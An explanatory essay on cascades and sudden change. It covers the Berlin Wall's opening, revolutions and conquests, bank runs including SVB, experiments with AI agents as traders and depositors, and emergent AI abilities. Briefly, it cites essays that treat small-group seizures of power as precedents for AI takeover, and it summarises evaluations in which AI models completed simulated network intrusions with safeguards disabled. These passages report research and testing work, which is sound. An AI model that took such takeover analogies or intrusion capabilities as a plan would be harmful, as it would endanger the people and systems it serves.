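The opening of the Berlin Wall shows how little an actor may understand about a step he takes on live television. By early November, thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West through Czechoslovakia, whose government was complaining, and demonstrators had rejected a draft travel law as too restrictive. On the morning of the 9th, four officials from the interior ministry and the secret police, the Stasi, met to write a rule letting people emigrate directly to West Germany. They thought it absurd to let people leave for good but not for a visit, so they included private trips.

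They did not intend to open the border that night. Travellers would still need official permission, and most would have to apply for it at a police office. Many had no passport. The press was to receive the text at 4 a.m. the next day, so that the offices and border guards had time to prepare.

Egon Krenz, who had replaced Honecker three weeks before, gave the paper to Günter Schabowski, the party's new spokesman, late that afternoon. Schabowski had not been in the room when the leadership discussed it, and he did not study it before his press conference at 6 p.m. This is roughly what followed:

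- **6:53 p.m.** A journalist asks about travel. Schabowski finds the paper and reads it out. Asked when the rule takes effect, he looks through his notes and says that, as far as he knows, it does so immediately, without delay.
- **7:05 p.m.** The Associated Press reports that East Germany is opening its borders.
- **8:00 p.m.** The main West German television news, which many East Germans watch, leads with the story. Some 80 people are at the Berlin crossings a quarter of an hour later.
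- **About 9:20 p.m.** The crowd at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing has grown so large that the guards let the most insistent people through. They stamp passports across the photograph, which is meant to stop the holders from coming back.
- **10:42 p.m.** A West German news presenter announces that the gates in the Wall stand wide open. Most of them are still shut, but more people set out to see.
- **About 11:30 p.m.** Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control at Bornholmer Strasse, has the barrier raised. By soon after midnight, all the Berlin crossings are open.

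News reports added to the cascade, because each one brought people to the Wall, and their presence made the next report more convincing. The presenter's statement at 10:42 was false when it was made, but it helped bring about what it described, much as the Japanese finance minister's had in 1927.

Schabowski had also removed the fear that normally kept thresholds high. Border guards had shot a young man dead at the Wall in February, and a crowd that demanded to cross would have been defying the state. On 9 November the people at Bornholmer Strasse believed they were following a government announcement, so at first they didn't have to be brave to join the queue.

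The outcome surprised Schabowski, who thought he was announcing a travel procedure, but it did not surprise everyone in the chain. When Jäger came on duty, he could not have foreseen that the decision to open the gate would be his, but he knew what would happen once the barrier went up. He had telephoned his superiors repeatedly and received no instruction he could carry out. According to Major (2014), in *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall*, he opened the gate against orders.

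### Who gained power?

Schabowski gained nothing, and his party expelled him within three months. The people who did gain from revolutions and conquests seldom foresaw the opportunity, but they could often use it faster than anyone else.

Havel was among those who least expected what happened. In February 1990 he told the United States Congress how he had become president, in a speech quoted by the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It in a post on the end of the Soviet Union. When the police arrested him on 27 October 1989, he did not know whether he would be held for two days or two years. A month later, a rock musician told him that he would probably be a candidate for president, and he thought it was a joke. Parliament elected him unanimously on 29 December.

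Havel had written years before that the system might be more fragile than it looked, so what surprised him was the timing and his own part in it. He was ready in other ways, having spent more than a decade among dissidents who knew and trusted one another. Two days after police beat student marchers in Prague on 17 November, they met in a theatre and founded Civic Forum, which negotiated with the government. Havel had not sought the power he first gained. By mid-December that was less true of his power, because he had accepted the nomination for president and was talking to the communist prime minister, who helped secure the votes of a communist parliament. As president, he could not hold Czechoslovakia together, and he resigned in July 1992 as it was breaking up. He then served ten years as president of the Czech Republic, a post with much less power than he had held in the winter of 1989.

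Lenin, by contrast, had wanted power for most of his adult life. He was in Zurich during the February revolution and had no part in it. The crowds in Petrograd formed partly by coincidence. On the first day there were food queues, a Women's Day march, and 20,000 workers locked out of a large factory. The Tsar's more reliable regiments were at the front, and the recruits who replaced them dispersed when they met the crowds. Nobody, including Lenin, had expected the garrison to collapse.

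Lenin reached Petrograd in April, after the German government let him cross its territory by train, and at first even his own party thought his demands unrealistic. In July he had to go into hiding. In late August a general, Lavr Kornilov, sent troops towards the capital, and the government needed the Bolsheviks' help to stop him, which revived the party and armed its supporters. Up to this point Lenin's rise was opportunistic, since every opening came from other people's mistakes. In October, by contrast, he pressed his central committee to vote for an uprising, and the Bolsheviks then took Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that draws historical analogies for the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes this as a small, disciplined group seizing the points through which everybody else had to coordinate. That is a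 fair description of October, but it would be misleading to assume that the same plan guided the nine months before.

The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in the elections of November 1917, and in January they closed the elected assembly to keep power. Kuran argues that revolutionary governments turn to repression so quickly, even against people who fought for them, because their leaders have just watched a seemingly solid government lose its support in days. They know that some of the people cheering them joined only when it became dangerous not to, and could leave just as fast. In Iran, the new government imprisoned or executed thousands of people who had risked their lives in demonstrations against the Shah.

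Cosimo de' Medici was better at keeping power than at taking it. Padgett and Ansell's reconstruction explains why he didn't need a plan in 1434. Many families in his party had ties to the Medici but few to one another, so they had nobody else to follow. His opponents were more closely connected and had several leaders with claims on their loyalty. When Rinaldo degli Albizzi called out his armed supporters that September to keep Cosimo's allies from bringing him back from exile, some hesitated and others went home. The Medici side assembled quickly, even without Cosimo in the city. His one preparation for trouble had been to move money out of his enemies' reach before they arrested him in 1433. His habit of committing himself to little then helped him keep power for thirty years, until he died a natural death. As far as anyone can tell from the records, he is the clearest example of opportunistic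 influence.

The Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru were the reverse. In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, argues that small forces took over large regions even though their technology was only moderately better, they quarrelled among themselves, and they started out knowing very little about the places they were invading. The Afonso of the title is Afonso de Albuquerque, who built up Portuguese power around the Indian Ocean in the same period.

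Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and a commission to explore and trade. He intended to go further, but he could not have planned the conquest that followed, because he did not yet know that the Aztec empire had subject peoples and enemies who would fight on his side. He learned this on the way and recruited them as allies. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited its men. Smallpox arrived with that force and killed a large part of the population before the capital fell in 1521. Cortés was an opportunist in the sense used here, because he wanted wealth and power and took steps toward them as they became available.

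Francisco Pizarro came closer to having a plan. He had Cortés's success to copy, and in 1529 the Spanish crown appointed him governor of Peru, which he had not yet conquered. In 1532, with 168 men, he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at a meeting, much as Cortés had seized Moctezuma. But he had not planned the epidemic and civil war that had just divided the empire.

Neither Cortés nor Pizarro kept control of what he had won. The crown removed Cortés from the government of Mexico within a few years, leaving him with a title and estates. Supporters of a rival Spanish faction killed Pizarro in his own house in 1541. Speed, nerve and a willingness to use terror had worked well against empires unfamiliar with the two men, but were less useful against royal officials and former partners who knew them.

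### Would it have happened anyway?

Kuran's own argument gives reason to doubt part of his evidence, because people who misreport their opinions under pressure before a revolution may also do so after it. A former official who says in 1980 that he always hated the Shah has an obvious reason to say so. Kuran admits this in a note, and observes that people tend to date their loss of faith in the old order earlier than it happened. For East Germany, Gieseke (2015) warns that later interviews are strongly coloured by the hardships that followed unification, which pushed some memories in the old order's favour. Slee also objected that observers cannot tell a silent opponent from a contented citizen before an uprising.

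The best reply uses evidence from before the event. In East Germany, an institute in Leipzig surveyed young people for years without publishing the results, which show that attachment to the state fell steeply in the late 1980s. This supports Kuran's view that opinion changed before behaviour did. It also suggests that part of the surprise was avoidable, because someone in the government could have read the results. Nothing comparable exists for France in 1789 or Russia in 1917, where the case for hidden opposition rests mostly on what people did once it was safe.

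Kuran says he studies only revolutions that nobody anticipated, like a medical researcher who studies sudden heart attacks in people who seemed healthy. This is a sensible way to learn how such revolutions work, but it cannot show how common they are or how often a similar trigger fails to start one. The Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi started the Arab Spring when he set himself on fire in December 2010, but Kuran told Mounk that there had been tens of earlier self-immolations without that result. Those failures fit Kuran's theory, which implies that most triggers should fail, but they also mean that the trigger explains very little by itself.

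The same selection makes the opportunists look more skilled than they were. Other exiles in Zurich in 1917 had programmes for Russia, but few people now remember them. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, led an expedition to Florida in 1528 with a royal commission much like Pizarro's. He landed about 300 men, and four survived. Kokotajlo answers that three conquests in a few decades are too many to put down to luck. That argument has some force, but the conquests of Mexico and Peru were not independent, since European diseases weakened both empires and Pizarro copied Cortés. After critics raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion may hold only in times of chaos and disruption. This qualification matters a great deal because it attributes much of the conquerors' success to the condition of the societies they conquered.

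Many historians would go further and attribute revolutions mainly to deeper causes. Tocqueville thought the French Revolution was inevitable even though it took the world by surprise. Writers have proposed many causes for the revolutions of 1989. The New York Review of Books lists several, including the Polish pope and the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans out through their border, and says everyone has a favourite. It also discusses the historian Stephen Kotkin's comparison of the collapse to a bank run, in which the communist establishment was already bankrupt. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* credits organisers across the region. Chirot, in *What happened in Eastern Europe*, doubts that any single kind of analysis can explain the collapse.

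Kuran accepts that such causes matter, because without them there would be no hidden opponents to bring into the open. But he replies that they are present in many more places than revolutions are. The economic shocks of the 1970s that supposedly brought down the Shah also hit Turkey, Brazil and India. In France between 1830 and 1960, according to a study he cites, the level of collective violence did not correlate with the degree of hardship.

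That last finding is weaker evidence against structural causes than it looks. *Regime change* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) presents a model in which citizens learn how widespread discontent is from the violence of a small revolutionary vanguard. The model has more than one equilibrium, or resting point. Structural conditions affect how many people mobilise in one equilibrium and have no effect in another. A researcher who pooled countries in both equilibria could find a weak correlation even if the conditions were decisive in half of the countries.

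The structural causes seem to explain the direction of events in 1989 much better than their speed. If Schabowski had kept to the planned release time, East Germans would probably have queued at police offices on 10 November, and the Wall would have lost most of its purpose within weeks, but the government would have had those weeks to negotiate. Three days before the press conference, an East German negotiator had been in Bonn asking for billions of marks in credit. Freer travel was the most valuable thing he could offer in return, and after the Wall opened on the night of the 9th, he had nothing left to offer.

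## How can a bank start the run that destroys it?

Kotkin compared the fall of communism to a run on a bank that was already bankrupt. But a run can also destroy a bank that would have paid all its depositors if they had waited. Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983, reprinted 2000) traces this danger to the main service banks provide. Banks let depositors withdraw at any time, even though they have put the money into loans they cannot quickly sell at a good price.

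### A hundred depositors

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, explains the model with small numbers. A hundred people each have $1 to put in an investment that is worth $1 if sold early and $2 if held to the end. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows yet which ones. Anyone who invests alone will therefore end up with either $1 or $2.

A bank can offer something in between. It takes the $100, buys the investment, and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If 25 people withdraw early, the bank sells 32 of its 100 units to pay them. The other 68 grow to $136, which is $1.81 for each of the remaining 75 depositors. The average payment is $1.68, less than the $1.75 average from investing alone. Cautious people still prefer the bank because it pays more if they need the money early.

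Every extra early withdrawal costs the bank $1.28 now, which would have grown to $2.56. If a fraction f of depositors withdraws early, each person who waits gets 2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f) dollars:

| Early withdrawals | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

A patient depositor who expects 56 withdrawals should wait, because waiting pays $1.29 and withdrawing pays $1.28. If she expects 57, she should withdraw, even if she doesn't need the money and has no doubts about the investment. The exact tipping point is 56.25% of depositors.

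If all the depositors expect 25 withdrawals, 25 people withdraw and the bank survives. If they all expect a run, all 100 try to withdraw, and the bank runs out of money after paying 78 of them in full and the next one a few cents. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. The depositors receive $168 in total in the calm case and $100 in the run, although nobody in the run has made a mistake, given what the others are doing.

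In Granovetter's terms, 25 people withdraw regardless of what others do, and the other 75 all have a threshold just above 56. The calm outcome is more stable here than in his crowd in the square, because nobody follows if two nervous people join the 25. A run starts only if most depositors switch at once from expecting 25 withdrawals to expecting more than 56. Diamond argues that this takes an event that nearly all of them see and believe the others have seen too. A newspaper story about the bank's poor results could do it even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it. He suggests that a bank should therefore have a large lobby or fast tellers, since passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun.

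A bank's own announcement meets Diamond's condition at least as well as a newspaper story does. To calm all its depositors at once, a bank has to say something they will all hear. If the announcement alarms them instead, each depositor knows that the others have heard it too. The notice at Toyokawa had this effect on a small scale.

### Does a run have to be a surprise?

The model has two possible outcomes and does not predict which will occur. Economists use the term "sunspot" for an irrelevant event that shifts everyone from one outcome to the other. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that supervisors cannot measure a sunspot or test a bank against one. The model would also fit any history of calm and panic. Slee made much the same objection to theories of hidden opinion.

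In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin avoided this problem in a model of currency attacks, using an approach known as *global games*. They assumed that people see slightly different information about the currency's strength, where earlier models gave everybody the same information. This small change can leave only one possible outcome. Goldstein and Pauzner did the same for the Diamond–Dybvig bank in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005). This was harder because the incentive to run stops rising once enough people have withdrawn to empty the bank.

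In their version, the investment may fail and pay nothing. Its chance of success depends on the bank's health, and each depositor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of it. If the bank is in very bad health, a patient depositor should withdraw whatever the others do. A depositor whose estimate is just above that level knows that many others probably have lower estimates and will withdraw, so she should withdraw too. The same reasoning then applies to someone with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. A bank can also be so healthy that waiting is safe whatever the others do, and the same kind of reasoning works downwards from there, making it safe to wait at slightly lower estimates. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single critical level of health. Everyone runs when the bank is clearly below that level, and only the people who need cash withdraw when it is clearly above.

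Most of these runs are still panics, because the patient depositors would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay. The bank's health matters mainly because each depositor uses it to judge what the others are likely to do.

The critical level depends on what the bank has promised. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at that level thinks every number of withdrawals from 25 to 100 is equally likely. Suppose the bank holds Diamond's investment and depositors care only about their average payment. If the bank promises $1.00 for early withdrawal, Goldstein and Pauzner's formula gives a run when the investment's chance of success is below 50%, which is when selling early is the better choice anyway. If it promises $1.10, a run occurs below about 80%. With the original $1.28, a run occurs even if the investment is certain to succeed, and the bank is safe only in the extreme case where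 early withdrawals do no harm to those who wait. Diamond's contract is the best possible only if runs never happen, so a bank that takes runs into account should promise less.

This makes runs less mysterious than they seemed in 1983. A forecaster who could measure a bank's health and knew its promises could predict whether it would have a run. But when depositors' estimates are accurate, withdrawals go from normal to total over a very narrow range of health. If a bank weakened slowly, withdrawals would stay normal almost until the day everyone withdrew, so a manager watching them would get hardly any warning.

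Rajan and Ruaño add that the predicted probability is only as reliable as the assumptions about who knows what, which are very hard to check while the run keeps producing news. The prediction of a single outcome also depends on depositors having different information. A striking public announcement gives them all the same information, which can bring back the two self-fulfilling outcomes. The theory is therefore better for ranking banks by fragility than for predicting what will happen after a particular press release.

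### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as investors put money into start-ups and the start-ups deposited it. The bank used much of this money to buy long-term bonds, mostly backed by the government or its agencies. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. Investment in start-ups also slowed that year, and customers began to draw down their deposits to pay their bills.

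According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, bonds made up 55% of SVB's assets, compared with 25% at other large banks. SVB had classed most of them as bonds it would hold until they matured, so it had to disclose their fall in value but did not have to deduct it on its balance sheet. Its main capital ratio was 12%, above the 10% average at comparable banks.

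On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a plan to strengthen its finances. It had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and it intended to raise $2.25 billion from shareholders. It also warned of lower growth and income, and said credit rating agencies might downgrade it. On the same day Silvergate, another Californian bank, said it was closing down.

Depositors took the plan as a sign of distress. The next day they withdrew more than $40 billion, and by the morning of 10 March the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more that day. Together, the two sums were roughly 85% of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve. SVB did not have enough cash or collateral to pay, and the state regulator closed it that morning. Washington Mutual, by comparison, lost $19 billion over 16 days when it failed in 2008.

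The depositors' reasoning was simpler than in Diamond's example, where patience earns an extra 53 cents on the dollar. A start-up with several million dollars at SVB gained almost nothing by leaving the money there for another day. Suppose a day's interest was 0.01% of the deposit and a failure would cost the company 10% of it. Then the company should have withdrawn if it thought the chance of failure the next day was more than one in a thousand. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, against 41% at comparable banks, so this reasoning applied to nearly all the money.

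Management knew most of what made the bank fragile, or could easily have found out. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with one breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and it responded partly by making the tests easier. It also removed hedges that would have paid out when interest rates rose, because, according to the Federal Reserve, it was more concerned with short-run profits and a possible fall in rates. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term results and took no account of risk. This looks more like Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" than ignorance.

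Management could not have known how depositors would respond to the announcement. It did not know their thresholds for withdrawing, and it did not control what Silvergate announced that day. No earlier American run had been nearly as fast, so a test based on past cases would have missed this one. It is less clear whether the bank could have foreseen the role of the venture capital firms. It knew that many of its customers had the same investors and talked to one another, so it could have guessed that they might leave together, but not that they would do so within a day. The bank evidently didn't expect a run, because if it had, it would hardly have announced that it needed $2.25 billion before it had the money.

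Most outsiders did not foresee the run either. On 1 March, 12 stock analysts rated the bank's shares "buy", 11 said "hold" and one said "sell". Rating agencies generally gave the bank a stable outlook. Supervisors had found many faults, and 31 of their findings were still open when the bank failed, but they continued to rate its liquidity (its ability to pay withdrawals) as satisfactory. Some investors did see trouble, and bets against the shares had been increasing since April 2022, about when the losses on the bonds became large. But investors who bet that the share price will fall may think the bank is unhealthy without predicting that depositors will empty it in two days.

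The Federal Reserve (2023) wrote its review with hindsight and did not examine what happened after 8 March. The review therefore explains the bank's fragility much better than it explains how the alarm spread, saying only that social media and the investors' network appear to have fuelled the run. The Federal Reserve was also reviewing its own supervision of the bank, though it criticises that supervision at length.

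### Insurance and suspension

The two usual remedies for runs remove a patient depositor's reason to withdraw when others do, so neither requires anyone to predict or prevent a trigger.

Suspension means the bank stops paying after a certain number of withdrawals. In Diamond's example it would stop after 25. The other 75 depositors would then be sure of their $1.81 however many people were queueing, so they would have no reason to queue. If depositors believe the bank will suspend payments, it never has to. But in practice the number of people who need cash varies, and in a month when 30 need it, five of them go without. Before deposit insurance, American banks regularly suspended payments to stop runs, which was unpopular.

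With deposit insurance, the government promises that depositors will get what the bank owes them, however many withdraw. A private insurer might run out of money in a large panic, but a government can raise taxes. In the model the promise costs nothing, because depositors who believe it don't run. A false rumour can still reach every depositor, but it no longer matters much whether they believe it or think their neighbours do.

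The drawback of deposit insurance is that insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains that the bank can then take excessive risks without fear of a run, so insurance needs good supervision. Diamond makes a similar point about badly designed regulation. Limits on the amount insured are meant to keep large depositors watchful, but at SVB they left nearly all deposits uninsured and so prone to a run, and depositors do not seem to have watched the bank closely until the last day. On 12 March the government guaranteed even SVB's uninsured deposits. That helped to calm depositors elsewhere, but it also gave large depositors a reason to expect the same treatment next time.

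### AI agents as traders and depositors

If people hand such decisions to AI agents, runs and bubbles could become rarer or more common, depending partly on whether the agents copy one another. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this by repeating, with AI agents, an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

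The traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal, white for good or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and the earlier trades. Before learning which colour they have drawn, they state what they would do in each case. A trader who would do the same thing with either signal is in an informational cascade. Hansen and Lee put four AI models in the traders' place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. Hansen and Lee (2026) give detailed results for two versions of the game:

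| | Professionals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Following the crowd never pays** | | |
| Bought on good signals and sold on bad ones | 46% | 61% |
| Traded the same way on either signal | 19% | 9% |
| **Following the crowd sometimes pays** | | |
| Bought on good signals and sold on bad ones | 51% | 97% |
| Traded the same way on either signal | 12% | 0% |

The models rarely ignored their signals, and when they did, they nearly always traded against the crowd. But this independence came partly from bad reasoning. In one session, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset would be worth 30 if its signal was bad, so it would sell in that case. It had left out what the earlier purchases revealed, and the correct value was 83. Following the crowd would have been the best choice in 37% of decisions in this version of the game, but the models never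 did so.

When Hansen and Lee told the models each time following the crowd was the best choice, the models followed it in 47% of decisions, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that builds a trading agent will presumably train it to make money, so this result may be the better guide to real markets. In another variation, red was the good signal and green the bad one. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, was not affected. All four models are now old, but the colour test shows a risk that doesn't depend on following the crowd. If many copies of a model misread a signal in the same way, they will all trade in the same wrong direction.

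Evidence on price bubbles is mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that AI traders mostly kept prices near the asset's real value in a type of experiment where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The AI traders' results also varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found pronounced human-like biases in AI traders in a similar market.

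A bank differs from all of these markets because each withdrawal leaves less for everyone else, so even an agent that never copies anyone may have good reason to leave. In Hansen and Lee's game, other people's trades provide information about the asset but do not change its value. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested bank runs more directly in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. They put seven recent models in charge of 15 deposits each, and the same model controlled every depositor in a given bank. Over twelve rounds, the agents saw their own position and the bank's published finances from the round before, and could not communicate. The bank was sound if they stayed, and nobody told them to cause trouble, but it failed in 77% of the trials.

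The result depended heavily on the model. The bank failed in all five trials with two GPT models, Claude Sonnet and GLM, but never with DeepSeek. Since the bank was the same each time, a forecaster would have done well just by knowing which model played the depositors. Forecasters don't have this advantage with human depositors, because nobody can put the same people through a practice crisis and count how many leave.

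Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which failure was likely unless the agents coordinated, so the 77% is not an estimate for real banks. The way they recorded decisions may also have made the bank less stable. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to draw its action at random. A person who was 95% sure of wanting to stay would normally stay, but an agent that reported 5% in every round would still have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in the twelve rounds.

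The team also tried three ways of letting depositors commit themselves to staying. When the bank offered to pay for such commitments, the failure rate fell to 46%, but the promised payments added to the bank's debts. The failure rate was 29% when the bank asked for commitments without payment, and 26% when depositors formed their own coalitions, whose members had to give notice before leaving. Commitments worked best when many agents made them in the first few rounds. Even with coalitions, the bank still failed every time with one of the GPT models.

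Rajan and Ruaño also used AI depositors, but as stand-ins for people. Their agents read one another's posts on a network modelled on Twitter activity during the SVB crisis. Runs were more likely and faster when a bank's depositors had more connections, even if its finances were the same. The risk of further failures rose sharply when the rate at which alarm spread between banks reached about 0.10. The researchers present this as a proof of concept rather than a calibrated forecast, so the exact figure should not be applied to real banks.

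Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Federal Reserve governor Cook's speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026) lists more correlated trading and collusion between models among the possible dangers. It also cites Hansen and Lee's finding that AI agents follow the crowd less than people do, which could mean fewer bubbles. The warnings and the finding may both be right, because agents can ignore one another and still act alike if they have the same training or are reacting to the same news.

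*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that having firms use different models is not enough of a precaution if those models still act in the same environment and respond to what happens there. SVB's depositors are a human example. They were separate companies with their own managers, but they withdrew their deposits together because they shared a bank and many of the same investors, and were reacting to the same announcement.

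## Do new AI abilities surprise the developer, and the model itself?

The managers of Silicon Valley Bank could have learned most of what they needed from their own accounts, but a company that trains an AI model has no comparable record of the model's abilities. It chooses the training data, model size and computing power, but nobody programs the abilities in, so the company discovers them by testing the model. Sometimes the tests reveal an ability that earlier models seemed to lack completely.

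### Sudden abilities or sudden scores?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Developers could already predict a larger model's loss, its average error in predicting text, because loss falls smoothly as models grow. But the paper argued that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results, because those results were flat.

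In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring created many of these jumps. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer to a sum, and the test counts only answers that are completely right. If the model gets each digit right half the time, it will get about 3% of the answers right. At 70% per digit it gets 17%, and at 90% it gets 59%. The test score rises sharply even though the model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when the three researchers replotted them with continuous measures, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

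*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the dispute in much these terms, but experiments have advanced it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer on two sets of multiple-choice questions. This probability can rise by any small amount, yet it showed the same sudden improvement as the ordinary scores once the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to add numbers in runs that differed only in their random starting point. Even on a continuous measure, the results fell into separate clusters, much as Granovetter's crowds, all drawn from the same city, could riot or stay calm.

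*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a possible reason for such surprises. Language models contain *attention heads*, components that pick out which earlier words matter for the next one. The study links new abilities to particular attention patterns, which a model learns abruptly and at partly random times. Larger models learn them sooner on average. The researchers could also bring out an ability before it would have appeared on its own by altering a few attention heads.

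Both sides were partly right, because all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, but some jumps remain when the scoring is continuous. Much of the evidence for the second point comes from small models and narrow tasks, so it does not show how many of the largest models' jumps would remain under continuous scoring. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) also describes the evidence for true emergence as incomplete. But a jump that comes from scoring can still matter, because someone who needs the whole sum gets little use from four correct digits. The developer could have used a smoother measure to foresee the jump only if it had known beforehand which one to watch.

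### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks work like long sums. If an agent has to complete n steps, any mistake is fatal, and each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the chance of finishing is pⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

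An agent has to raise its reliability per step from 97.7% to 99.9% to go from one success in ten to nine in ten on a task of 100 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of only about two percentage points, even though mistakes have to become more than twenty times rarer.

Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps and never notices will finish a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. If it repairs 50% of its mistakes, it will finish 8% of the time, and if it repairs 90%, it will finish 61% of the time. A developer who taught an agent to check its work could therefore see a sudden improvement on long tasks, even if the agent's first attempts at each step were no better.

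Results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, allow a rough check of the formula. The institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If all the steps were equally hard, three successes in ten would imply a reliability of about 96% per step and an average of only 18 steps completed. The later steps were probably harder, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

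### Two tests that models passed in 2026

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* introduced a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder reported that people could solve every game, while every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize lists later scores of 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November.

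Some of this rise comes from how ARC Prize ran the test. In its standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted setup it also keeps its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. With low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% in the standard setup. The July score for GPT-5.6 was probably also too low. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, a co-founder of ARC Prize in effect conceded that its settings had put the model at a disadvantage. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup was about twice the best score on the list before September.

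ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need more moves than a person. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a "binary-like pattern", in which a leading model that has understood a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do. This is a good example of observer surprise, because the test's designers were wrong about how models would pass it. The pattern is less clear across the whole field, where two models from September scored 35% and 72%, and some new ones were still below 1% in October.

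The AI Security Institute had expected its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, to hold "for a lot longer" than it did, according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had strengthened the network's security and left no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) counts 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. The network had no defenders watching it, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a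 Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a large but partial improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy hacking challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. A rough calculation with the formula for long tasks suggests that Astra made mistakes 1.6 to 4.3 times less often than Sol, far short of the twentyfold reduction needed to go from one success in ten to nine in ten.

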